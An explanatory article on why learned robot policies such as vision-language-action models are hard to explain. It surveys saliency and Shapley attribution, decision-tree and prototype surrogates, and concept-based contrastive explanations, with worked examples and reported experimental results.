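# Explaining learned robot policies and aligning their representations with human concepts

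## Why is a learned robot policy hard to explain?

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes, together with any instruction, to its next action. Engineers once wrote these functions by hand. Many of the policies that now let robot arms sort groceries or fold laundry are instead learned by training a neural network, which means an algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its actions are good enough. Researchers who work on explaining such policies try to establish why a network moved the arm as it did. Researchers in a related field, representation alignment, try to make the network's internal description of a scene match the one a person would use. Both tasks are hard because a learned policy computes with long lists of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything people have a word for.

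Classical controllers mostly avoid this problem. For example, a controller for one joint might multiply the gap between the target angle and the measured angle by 0.5. With a target of 40 degrees and a reading of 30, it issues a command of 5, and anyone can see from the formula that it did so because the joint was ten degrees short. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that classical pipelines rest on explicit models of kinematics, dynamics and control. Their variables are angles, distances and forces because an engineer defined them that way. The drawback is that somebody has to think of every variable in advance. A robot carrying a mug of coffee should perhaps attend to the tilt of the mug and its distance from the owner's laptop as well as to efficient movement, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning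 Human and Robot Representations*, consider it unrealistic to list beforehand every feature that may matter to a person. A learned policy doesn't need such a list, but its internal variables no longer have meanings assigned by an engineer.

### From camera image to motor command

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that developers make by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions. One example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. Both top entries in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, built on π0.5. It remains a common base for further training, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

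Suppose a robot is instructed to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. A vision encoder turns the camera images into a series of vectors in the same space that the model uses for words. The instruction and the joint readings also become vectors in this space. In *π0.5* (2025), each vector is a list of 2,048 numbers. Eighteen layers of a language model then transform these vectors, and each layer mixes information between them. The action expert, a smaller network with 300 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers, runs alongside the language model. It takes input from the language model but sends nothing back. It starts with random noise in place of the next stretch of motion and refines the noise over several rounds. The training method, flow matching, teaches the network which way to push the noise so that it becomes a plausible movement. In each round, a final linear layer converts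 the expert's vectors into the correction to apply.

The policy outputs a chunk of up to 50 future actions. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, each action is seven numbers: three for displacement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The controller carries out the first few actions, takes new pictures and starts again.

Each intermediate list is a feature vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, such as twice the first minus the third, along which some property of the scene may vary. "Representation" refers to either the mapping from observations to feature vectors or the vectors themselves.

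Other models also pair a vision-language backbone with a flow-matching action expert, including the one described in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). In an older design, used by OpenVLA, the language model outputs actions one token at a time without a separate action expert, and rarely used entries in its vocabulary are reassigned to represent movements. Some teams now also let a general-purpose language model operate the robot by writing code or calling learned skills. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* uses such an agent for 14 tasks and the learned policy for the rest.

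### Training constrains actions, not coordinates

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training brings the network's actions closer to theirs. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training increases the total reward it can expect. In both methods the score depends on the actions, and nothing requires coordinate 412 to stand for the distance to the basket. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks.

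A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a motor command is the weighted sum w·z, where z = (2, 1) is the feature vector and w = (3, −1) holds the weights. The same vector can be described by the normalised sum and difference of its entries, (2 + 1)/√2 and (2 − 1)/√2, and the weights can be rewritten in the same way.

| Description | First contribution | Second contribution | Command |
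|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 5 |
| Sum and difference | 3/√2 × 2/√2 = 3 | 1/√2 × 4/√2 = 2 | 5 |

In the first row, the second coordinate subtracts from the movement, while in the second row both coordinates add to it. If we instead rotate the axes until the first lies along w, the first coordinate contributes all 5 and the second contributes nothing. The command is the same for every possible z, so changing the coordinates changes the "explanation" without changing the policy. Any training score computed from the actions is therefore the same too.

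In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found it useful to change coordinates in real robot policies, π0.5 and three versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, before rounding their numbers to four bits. They multiply a feature vector by an invertible matrix T and the weights applied to it by the inverse of T. The two cancel, so before rounding the policy computes exactly the same function. In the language part of the model, T combines coordinates in blocks of 64 by a normalised pattern of additions and subtractions. The sum and difference above is the two-coordinate case of this pattern.

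This freedom is greater in language models. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that one can rotate the vectors passing between the layers of a transformer, the type of network inside most VLAs, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. The theorem applies to networks that use RMSNorm normalisation. It does not apply directly to networks that use the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, but engineers can first convert these networks to the RMSNorm form.

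The argument fails when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. For example, a common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If the same vector is written as a sum and a difference, each divided by √2, its entries are 1/√2 and 3/√2. Both are positive, so the function leaves them unchanged, and converting back gives (2, −1). The result now depends on which coordinates are used. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes the individual coordinates special. They reserve the word "neuron" for those coordinates.

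*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested whether retraining could compensate for rotating a network's layers. The researchers took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to its first layer just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it, then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, so the coordinates inside such layers are not arbitrary. The rotations did about as much damage as leaving the frozen layers at random values, and the damage grew with depth.

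Individual neurons also don't reliably play the same role in different networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image networks trained from different random starts resemble each other more in their original coordinates, where each axis is a neuron, than after a rotation, which suggests some similarity between their neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that even the best one-to-one pairing of neurons left two such networks far from equivalent, and that making the networks wider did not help. An engineer who works out what a neuron does in one policy should therefore not expect to find a neuron that does the same thing after retraining.

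### Properties share coordinates

A coordinate that the architecture makes special may still have no single meaning. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated one reason with a small network that had to store five properties of its input in a vector with two coordinates. When the properties were usually present together, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Two axes are too few for each of the five arrows to have its own, so each coordinate helps represent several properties, and most properties need both coordinates.

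They call this superposition. It causes some interference, since one active property looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare properties are seldom active at the same time. Larger vectors can hold many more properties with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Superposition is less certain in large networks than in the toy model, and Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses. The symptom is well documented, though. In a pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an automated evaluation of 100 randomly chosen neurons in a vision model had a success rate of 28%.

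Some parts of a robot policy are easier to interpret than others, however. Häon and colleagues studied individual neurons in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, by listing the vocabulary entries closest to the vector each neuron writes into the network. Many lists had a recognisable theme, so some meaning is held in single neurons. Such themes were about as common as in the language model from which π0 was built. Other meaning is more likely to be found in directions that span many coordinates. Sparse autoencoders are networks that look for these directions by splitting a feature vector into a few of them. Barez and colleagues also allow for units of information that a network reuses consistently but that have no natural human description, and no method may be able to translate these.

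### The output is a motion, and the motion changes the input

A reader can check a chatbot's answer against the question, but cannot check a robot policy's seven numbers for displacement, rotation and grip in the same way. The same small movement to the left might begin a reach for the soup, avoid the milk carton or correct an earlier overshoot. Telling these apart requires a whole rollout, one complete run of the policy on a task, and sometimes even that is not enough.

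A learned robot policy can be hard to explain because different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a VLA in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that puts the alphabet soup in the basket, as its training demonstrations did. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. The successful run suggests that the policy understands "basket", but the failure raises the possibility that it had learned to go to where baskets usually stood.

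Failures are also hard to trace because each action changes what the cameras see next. In the LIBERO tests by Ho and colleagues, π0.5 executed five actions per decision for up to 520 steps, so an episode could involve up to 104 decisions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. If the gripper closes on empty air at decision 60, that decision may have been sensible given the camera image. The failure could have begun at decision 20, when an error of a few millimetres produced a slightly unfamiliar view, which led to a slightly worse action.

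An explanation method built for single decisions can score each part of a camera image by its influence on one action. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such scores do not show how the action serves a long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For a policy trained purely by imitation, these questions may have no answer, because the policy was trained to reproduce the next movements and need not have formed an explicit plan.

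### What an explanation has to do

The two broad responses are post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a policy's decisions after training, and interpretability by design, in which the policy is built so that people can follow its decisions directly. A decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, can be trained to imitate a finished neural network and read as a post-hoc account of it, or it can be the policy itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) illustrates the usual trade-off in imitation with a network that played a Mario game. Deeper trees came closer to the network's performance but were harder to read. The survey also separates local explanations, which cover one choice, from global explanations, which cover the whole policy.

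A tree trained to imitate the network can choose the same actions for different reasons. This is why an explanation's faithfulness matters, meaning the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the action rather than just sounding right. Matching the policy's outputs does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Correct arithmetic does not prove it either, since both rows of the table above are correct.

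Interventions provide a better test, but the effect of deleting a coordinate depends on how the vector is described. Changing the vector in the example from (2, 1) to (1, 1) lowers the command from 5 to 2, whichever coordinates are used. But deleting "the first coordinate" gives a command of −1 in the original description and 2 in the rewritten one. Anyone making a claim about what caused the movement therefore has to specify a direction in the feature vector and give some reason to identify that direction with the basket, the soup or something else a person would recognise.

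How much faithfulness matters depends on who is asking. An engineer wants to find and repair a fault. If the robot that dropped the soup did ignore the basket, more varied basket positions in the training data might help, but a policy that misread the instruction would need a different repair. An unfaithful explanation leads the engineer to the wrong one. A user wants to know what the robot will do next and how to correct it, preferably without technical detail. Baier and colleagues observe that people readily attribute agency to systems that act over time, so explanations of these systems may have to refer to intentions, beliefs and abilities. Such explanations are easy to follow, but also easy to believe when they are wrong. After an injury, an investigator has to work out which of a hundred linked decisions led to it, and whether the cause lay in the policy, the instruction or the surroundings.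 A simplified account may be enough for this, as long as it describes a process the robot actually carried out.

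## What can explanations added after training show?

Post-hoc explanations come mainly from two families of methods. Attribution methods score each part of the input for its influence on the action, and people usually view the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, over the camera image. Surrogate methods train a simpler, readable policy to imitate the network. (Other methods summarise a policy by picking out a few important moments from its runs.) For the robot that dropped the soup, an attribution might show whether the pixels of the basket affected the movement, while a surrogate might give a rule such as "if the gripper is past this point, open it". Neither kind of explanation requires knowing what the coordinates of the feature vectors mean.

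### Scoring the parts of the input

Gradient saliency measures how much the action would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, so one backward pass gives this measurement for every pixel. *STAR* (2026), which proposes a way to steer VLAs while they run, averages the actions in a predicted chunk, measures the sensitivity of that average to each pixel, and reports what fraction of the total falls on the task's key object. However, gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. If the command to close the gripper has already reached its limit, slightly changing a cup's pixels has no effect, and the cup scores near zero even if the gripper would have stayed open without the cup there.

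Many teams instead plot attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer mixes information from other vectors into the one it is computing. Obtaining them takes no extra computation, but a large weight does not establish that the information changed the action. The steering in *STAR* made actions more sensitive to the key object's pixels without visibly shifting attention towards the object.

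Perturbation methods make larger changes to the input and measure how the output changes. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run π0.5 on a clean image, blur a random selection of patches, run it again and record the squared difference between the two actions. They add that difference to the score of every blurred patch and repeat the procedure 100 times, so patches whose blurring tends to change the action get high scores. Explaining one decision takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision, so the method is fast enough for studying recordings but too slow to use during control.

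Removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose a policy moves the gripper 6 cm when it has both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, 6 cm with the fixed camera alone, 2 cm with the wrist camera alone and not at all with neither. Removing the wrist camera changes nothing, so it scores zero, although it can guide part of the movement by itself. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among players, average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive. If the fixed camera comes first, it adds 6 and the wrist camera adds 0. If the wrist camera comes first, it adds 2 and the fixed camera adds 4. The fixed camera therefore gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and the wrist camera (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the two add up to the full 6 cm. For n inputs, the value of input i is

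φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, and v(C) is the output when the policy has only the inputs in C. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each gets a value of 1/3. Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions: they add up to the whole effect, interchangeable inputs score equally, an input that never matters scores zero, and scores combine linearly when games do. These guarantees depend on v(C), the value assigned to each subset C of the inputs, but a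 policy needs all its inputs to produce an action. The analyst must therefore fill in the missing ones, either with values that are plausible given the remaining inputs or with values drawn regardless of them, and the two choices can give different scores. The second might combine a picture of an arm above the table with joint readings from an arm inside the basket.

Beechey and colleagues also point out that influence on an action differs from influence on its outcome. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure influence on the outcome by letting v be the success of the whole task. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of eight actions. They split a successful rollout into phases and treated each input in each phase (fixed camera, wrist camera, joint state or instruction) as a player. They then reran the task from the start with some players replaced, for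 example by an average image or an empty instruction. A task with five phases has 20 players and over a million subsets. Sampling 128 orderings reduces this to 2,688 rollouts, which is practical in simulation but hardly practical on a real arm. In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases, so one score per input for the whole task would have hidden the change.

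These scores do not identify which property the policy used. If the basket is highlighted, the policy may depend on its colour, position or edge against the table, and all three would produce much the same map. Even the location can be misleading. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) combine gradients with attention weights across all the rounds in which a flow-matching policy refines its motion, and some of their maps highlight image corners that are irrelevant to the task. They attribute this to a known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. If so, those corners do influence the action, but a person looking at the image could not see why.

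### The tests on game-playing agents

The best-known critique of saliency maps for learned policies is *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which concerns Atari games. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on such maps. Only three of these claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy."

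They then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game rather than the pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which seemed to support a popular belief that such agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the bright area did not follow the tunnel, as the belief would predict it should. Its strength also depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

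In Amidar, a maze game, the map often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, while the brightness of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how. Observers also thought that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, but moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

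These experiments show that a natural reading of a saliency map can be wrong, and that checking it requires an experiment on the scene. They covered one agent in each of two games, so they don't measure how often claims based on saliency maps fail.

A different check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper pictures, kept giving similar maps even after the whole network had been randomised. Its maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would. *Disentangling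 Visual Transformers* (2025) quantifies the comparison by ranking the map's pixels by brightness before and after randomisation and computing the correlation between the rankings.

The idea behind the check is more settled than its results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on images built from several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still lead people to explain a trained policy incorrectly, as the Breakout maps did.

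### The tests on robot policies

Researchers now test attribution on VLAs by altering the input, and several have the robot act on the altered input. Agrawal and colleagues tested Evo-1, a small flow-matching VLA, on LIBERO and the 50 simulated tasks of Meta-World. Each time the policy received a new image, they recomputed the attribution map, hid the 10% of image patches that ranked highest, and executed the resulting actions. If the map correctly identifies the patches the policy relies on, hiding them should sharply lower the success rate.

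| Patches hidden | Success on Meta-World | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Top 10% by attention in early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Top 10% by GRAF-VLA | 18.8% | 59.5% |

Both kinds of map find regions that the policy needs. Which one is better depends on the benchmark, and the comparison slightly favours GRAF-VLA because the researchers tuned its settings for each benchmark but left the attention method at its published values. On Meta-World, hiding the attention method's patches shifted the next actions slightly more than hiding GRAF-VLA's, but the order reversed when the robot acted on the altered outputs for a whole task. Kim and Park found a similar difference between immediate and whole-task effects. When they replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest, their rollout-based ranking scored 0.81 for loss of task success, compared with 0.67 for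 a ranking by immediate change in action and 0.28 for a random one. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs restored success in few rollouts under any method. Their results come from one model in simulation, with phases taken from one successful run per task.

An old objection to all such tests, noted by Atrey and colleagues, is that blurring or masking creates images that no real state of the game could produce, so a network's response to them may mean little. Kim and Park checked how much this mattered by repeating their analysis with average images, grey images, blur and noise. The importance rankings from any two of these correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, so the order was fairly stable, though the exact values were not.

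Some of the new work aims to predict failure from the maps. Zhang and colleagues computed what share of the highest-scoring patches lay on irrelevant background, and compared it with success across 41 simulated tasks, some unlike anything in the policy's training. The policy, π0.5, failed more often on tasks where it relied more on the background, with a correlation of −0.77 between that share and success. However, they tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring", and this was the strongest result. Unfamiliar tasks may also both increase reliance on the background and lower success, without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues also report that their maps track changes in the action better than attention maps do, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.49 to 0.64. But they build their maps from changes in the action, so part of that advantage comes from the choice of test.

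*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest illustration of what intervention adds. In both π0.5 and OpenVLA, strong attention overlapped more with the robot and the task's objects together than with the objects alone. It also moved sensibly as the task progressed, for instance from a stove to the moka pot that belonged on it. The researchers then painted over parts of the scene with background. Hiding the target objects lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 percentage points, more than any other mask. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 48 points when they hid the objects and by 69 when they hid the robot's body. A person looking only at the attention maps might have concluded that both policies find the object and act on it.

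The new tests meet a higher standard than the 46 claims in the Atari survey, but most still show only whether a region matters. To find out which property of the basket the policy uses, researchers have to change only that property, as Grant and colleagues did by moving the basket five centimetres.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps usually accept most of this criticism. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend the maps as an exploratory tool, and give a template for turning one into a testable claim: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. An engineer who sees the basket's usual spot light up after the basket has moved has a specific experiment to choose from thousands of possible ones. The Amidar maps were useful in this way, because few people would have thought to tamper with the score display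 if it had not been so bright, and the agent turned out to depend on it.

Saliency maps can also be useful for purposes other than explanation. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) uses saliency to guide changes to the training images of robot policies. A misleading map does limited harm there, because the engineer judges the retrained policy by its performance. An untested map is weak evidence in an accident investigation, because the investigator has no such check.

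### Copying the policy into a readable form

A decision tree gives the rule that connects what the policy sees to what it does, which a heat map never does. The standard method for extracting a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER needs a trained network and its Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state.

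1. Let the network control the system, and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Resample the records so that states where a mistake would be expensive appear more often. The weight of a state is the value of following the network minus the Q-value of the worst available action.
3. Train a decision tree on the resampled records.
4. Let the tree control the system, and ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reaches. Add these records to the earlier ones.
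5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Step 4 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger, and addresses a common failure of imitation. A copy trained only on the network's own runs has no examples of what happens after a mistake, so one small error can take it into states where it has no guidance. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in attempts to compress VLAs into smaller ones. Step 2 is VIPER's own contribution. If the best action in a state is worth 100 and the worst 99, confusing them hardly matters, so the weight is 1. If the worst is worth 20, the weight is 80, and the tree uses its limited number of branches on such states.

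The trees earned perfect reward in Atari Pong and in balancing a pole on a moving cart. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. In a toy version of Pong, the proof attempt exposed a case in which the tree would lose, and a slightly longer paddle fixed it.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between being able to trace VIPER's larger trees and understanding them. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) produced trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can follow the up to 15 tests behind one decision in the smaller tree but can't keep all 1,800 in mind, so the tree explains individual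 decisions but hardly explains the policy as a whole.

The variables that a tree tests are a more serious obstacle for robots. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as ready-made numbers. A VLA receives pixels, and a test on the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. Building the tree on the feature vector instead gives tests like "coordinate 412 is above 0.3", which are easy to follow but have no clear meaning. The choice of coordinates also affects the tree's size. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many small tests to approximate a boundary that depends on a sum of two variables, while a change of axes could reduce them to one. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) encountered this problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, where they copied a network that balances a pole. They added a variable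 by hand, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, and could then limit the tree to seven levels. They knew which combination to add because the physics of a pendulum is simple. Trees that test concepts people have named in advance avoid the problem, provided that a policy can work from those concepts.

The tree that copied the network kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, as the network had. But it switched the force rapidly from one direction to the other, while the network pushed smoothly, so the tree was wrong as an account of how the network balances the pole.

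Agreement on individual actions is a stricter measure, often reported as the share of held-out states in which the copy and the network choose the same action. Even when this share is high, the two can diverge over a whole task. If a copy agrees 99% of the time and its disagreements are independent, the chance of agreeing throughout an episode of 104 decisions is about 35%. The average is also a poor measure of agreement in situations that are rare in the test data, such as a basket in an unusual place. These are often the situations that need explaining. VIPER does not apply directly to most VLAs because it assumes a short list of possible actions rather than continuous motions.

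Prototype methods avoid some of these difficulties by keeping part of the original network. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), a person picks a few easily recognised states as prototypes and specifies how strongly each should count towards each action. The original network's fixed encoder turns the current state and the prototypes into feature vectors, which a small trainable layer converts into a form suited to comparison. Each action is a weighted sum of the current state's similarities to the prototypes. Training adjusts only this layer until the sums match the original agent's actions. For a robot arm, the explanation might be "the gripper opened because this moment resembles this picture of an object above a basket". *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports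 that an earlier version, Prototype-Wrapper Networks, preserves the original agent's performance, and proposes a way to pick the prototypes automatically.

The rewritten policy computes its action from these similarities, so the explanation is faithful to that policy, though not necessarily to the original. But the similarities are computed from feature vectors, so the current moment may resemble the picture because there is a basket under the gripper, because the arm is stretched out to the same angle, or because the light is the same. A person reading the explanation will usually assume it is the basket.

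## Can a decision be explained in the user's own terms?

Heat maps and prototypes do not show the user which property of the basket mattered. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from properties the user has already named, such as "the gripper is holding the cup". Each of these properties, called concepts, is either true or false in a given state. The method produces post-hoc symbolic explanations, which are short statements about these concepts.

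An explanation in the user's own terms answers contrastive questions, which ask why the robot did one thing rather than another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reports that several studies have found that people's questions about plans take this form. The contrast also shortens the answer, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) treats it as a filter on the full explanation. "Why did you put the cup in the sink?" could need a long answer, but "Why not in the dishwasher?" may need only "The dishwasher was running."

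### Finding the missing precondition

The user looks at the agent's plan and proposes an alternative, called a foil. The method runs the foil in the agent's model of the task or in a simulator. If a step fails, the method reports a missing precondition, a concept that had to be true for the action to work but was false at that point. If the foil works but costs more than the plan, the method reports the conditions that raised its cost. If the foil does at least as well as the plan, the agent can adopt it.

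The method first trains a small classifier to recognise each concept, using the user's examples of states where the concept is true and states where it is false.

Suppose a user asks why the robot didn't lift a cup straight away, and the lift fails in simulation. The search then works as follows:

1. List the concepts that were false when the lift failed. Here they are "holding the cup", "cup upright" and "drawer closed".
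2. Start from a state in the plan or the foil, take a few random actions, and try the lift from wherever they lead.
3. Each time the lift succeeds, cross out every candidate that was false just before it.
4. When the sampling budget runs out, return a candidate that is left. If none is left, report that the vocabulary lacks the concept needed.

| State before the lift | Holding the cup | Cup upright | Drawer closed |
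|---|---|---|---|
| First successful lift | true | false | true |
| Second successful lift | true | true | false |

The first successful lift rules out "cup upright" as a precondition, and the second rules out "drawer closed", so the lift failed because the gripper was not holding the cup. Failed lifts don't rule out any precondition, since any missing one could have caused them.

The search finds concepts that were true whenever the lift worked, which need not be causes. If "the wrist camera sees only the cup" is true every time the gripper holds the cup, the search keeps that concept too. The search also assumes that an action needs all its preconditions at once. If the robot can lift a cup by gripping it or by suction, each condition is false in some successful lift, and the search removes both. Sreedharan and colleagues handle this by adding compound concepts such as "gripped or held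 by suction". The existing classifiers can evaluate these without new labels, but the list of candidates grows.

### Allowing for classifier errors

With strict elimination, one misclassified image could rule out the correct candidate. The method therefore gives each candidate a probability and updates it after every successful action.

Suppose the cup is upright in 60% of states, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, and "cup upright" starts with a 50% chance of being a precondition. The lift succeeds, but the classifier's output is "not upright". If the concept is a precondition, the cup must have been upright and the classifier made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.05. If it is not a precondition, the probability of this output is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. The updated probability is

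0.05 / (0.05 + 0.41) ≈ 11%.

A second such output lowers it to 1.5% and a third to 0.2%. Sreedharan and colleagues dropped candidates once they fell below 1%.

An output of "true" raises the probability most for rare concepts and hardly at all for concepts that are true almost everywhere. One successful lift with the output "upright" raises the probability for "cup upright" from 50% to 62%. If the gripper holds the cup in only 10% of states, the same evidence raises the probability for "holding the cup" from 50% to 87%.

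These calculations assume that a concept irrelevant to an action is equally common in states where the action works and in states generally. In one of the test games, the largest difference was under two percentage points. The experiments also treated concepts as independent, although users often listed several names for the same thing.

### Explaining a higher cost

To explain why a foil has a high cost, the method looks for statements of the form "when these concepts are true, this action costs at least k". It estimates k as the action's lowest cost among the sampled states where the concepts are true. Suppose pushing a box costs 10 from a pink cell and 1 from anywhere else. The lowest sampled cost is 10 for pushes from a pink cell but 1 for pushes with a wall on the left, so only the pink cell explains a high cost. A foil with three pushes from pink cells costs at least 30, so a plan that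 costs 20 is better.

The search first tries single concepts for each step, then tries combinations only if the total doesn't exceed the plan's cost. An estimate of k can be too high if the sampling missed a lower-cost case, so these statements also come with a confidence value.

### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on video games rather than robots. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, they wrote ten concepts for each of two screens and made up four failing foils. In one foil, the player walks into a skull instead of jumping over it, and the missing precondition is "no skull on the left". They also made two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. One version added a switch, and the other added pink cells that carry a penalty. Thirteen people played these versions and listed concepts, and the researchers used 18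 of the concepts for one version and 32 for the other. Scripts labelled the examples, and the classifiers averaged over 99% accuracy.

The method found the expected answer in every case, with sampling budgets of 500 for Montezuma's Revenge and 750 for the Sokoban costs. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the costs but only about 0.5 on the first Montezuma screen, where the correct concepts were true in most states. It still selected the correct concepts there because sampling had eliminated the other candidates, which works only if the correct answer is among the candidates.

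In the first user study, graduate students chose between the method's concept-based explanation and a plainer one that gave only the failing action or the cost of each step. For failures, 19 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation. For costs, the main results give 16 of 20, but the appendix gives 14, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The chosen explanations scored 3.5 for failures and 3.2 for costs on a five-point scale of completeness.

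In another study, students played the version of Sokoban in which the switch had to be on before the box would move. After an invalid move, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map. The 23 students shown preconditions took an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps to finish, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the 25 shown maps. The maps highlighted the switch, but the concept explanation came close to stating the solution. The study measured how well people learned the game, not whether they could predict the agent's moves.

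### The case for a shared vocabulary

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, argues more generally that people need symbols to communicate with AI systems, whether or not the systems need them for their own reasoning, because the alternatives are worse. People could learn the machine's internal representation, or both sides could exchange raw images, videos and trajectories, which takes too much mental effort when the task involves explicit rules. A shared vocabulary also works in both directions, so a user who understands "in the storage area" in an explanation can tell the robot to keep out of it. Abstractions that a system learns for its own efficiency may not serve this purpose, because they may not match any concept people use.

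The vocabulary may be incomplete, and the method detects this only when it has eliminated every candidate. If nobody has named "holding the cup" but "gripper below the shelf" was true in every sampled success, the method returns the gripper's position as the answer without any warning. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using saliency maps to prompt people for missing concepts, and acknowledge that a system with superhuman abilities might have to teach people new ones. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) addresses the related problem of describing an agent's capabilities when the user's vocabulary is too imprecise to express them directly.

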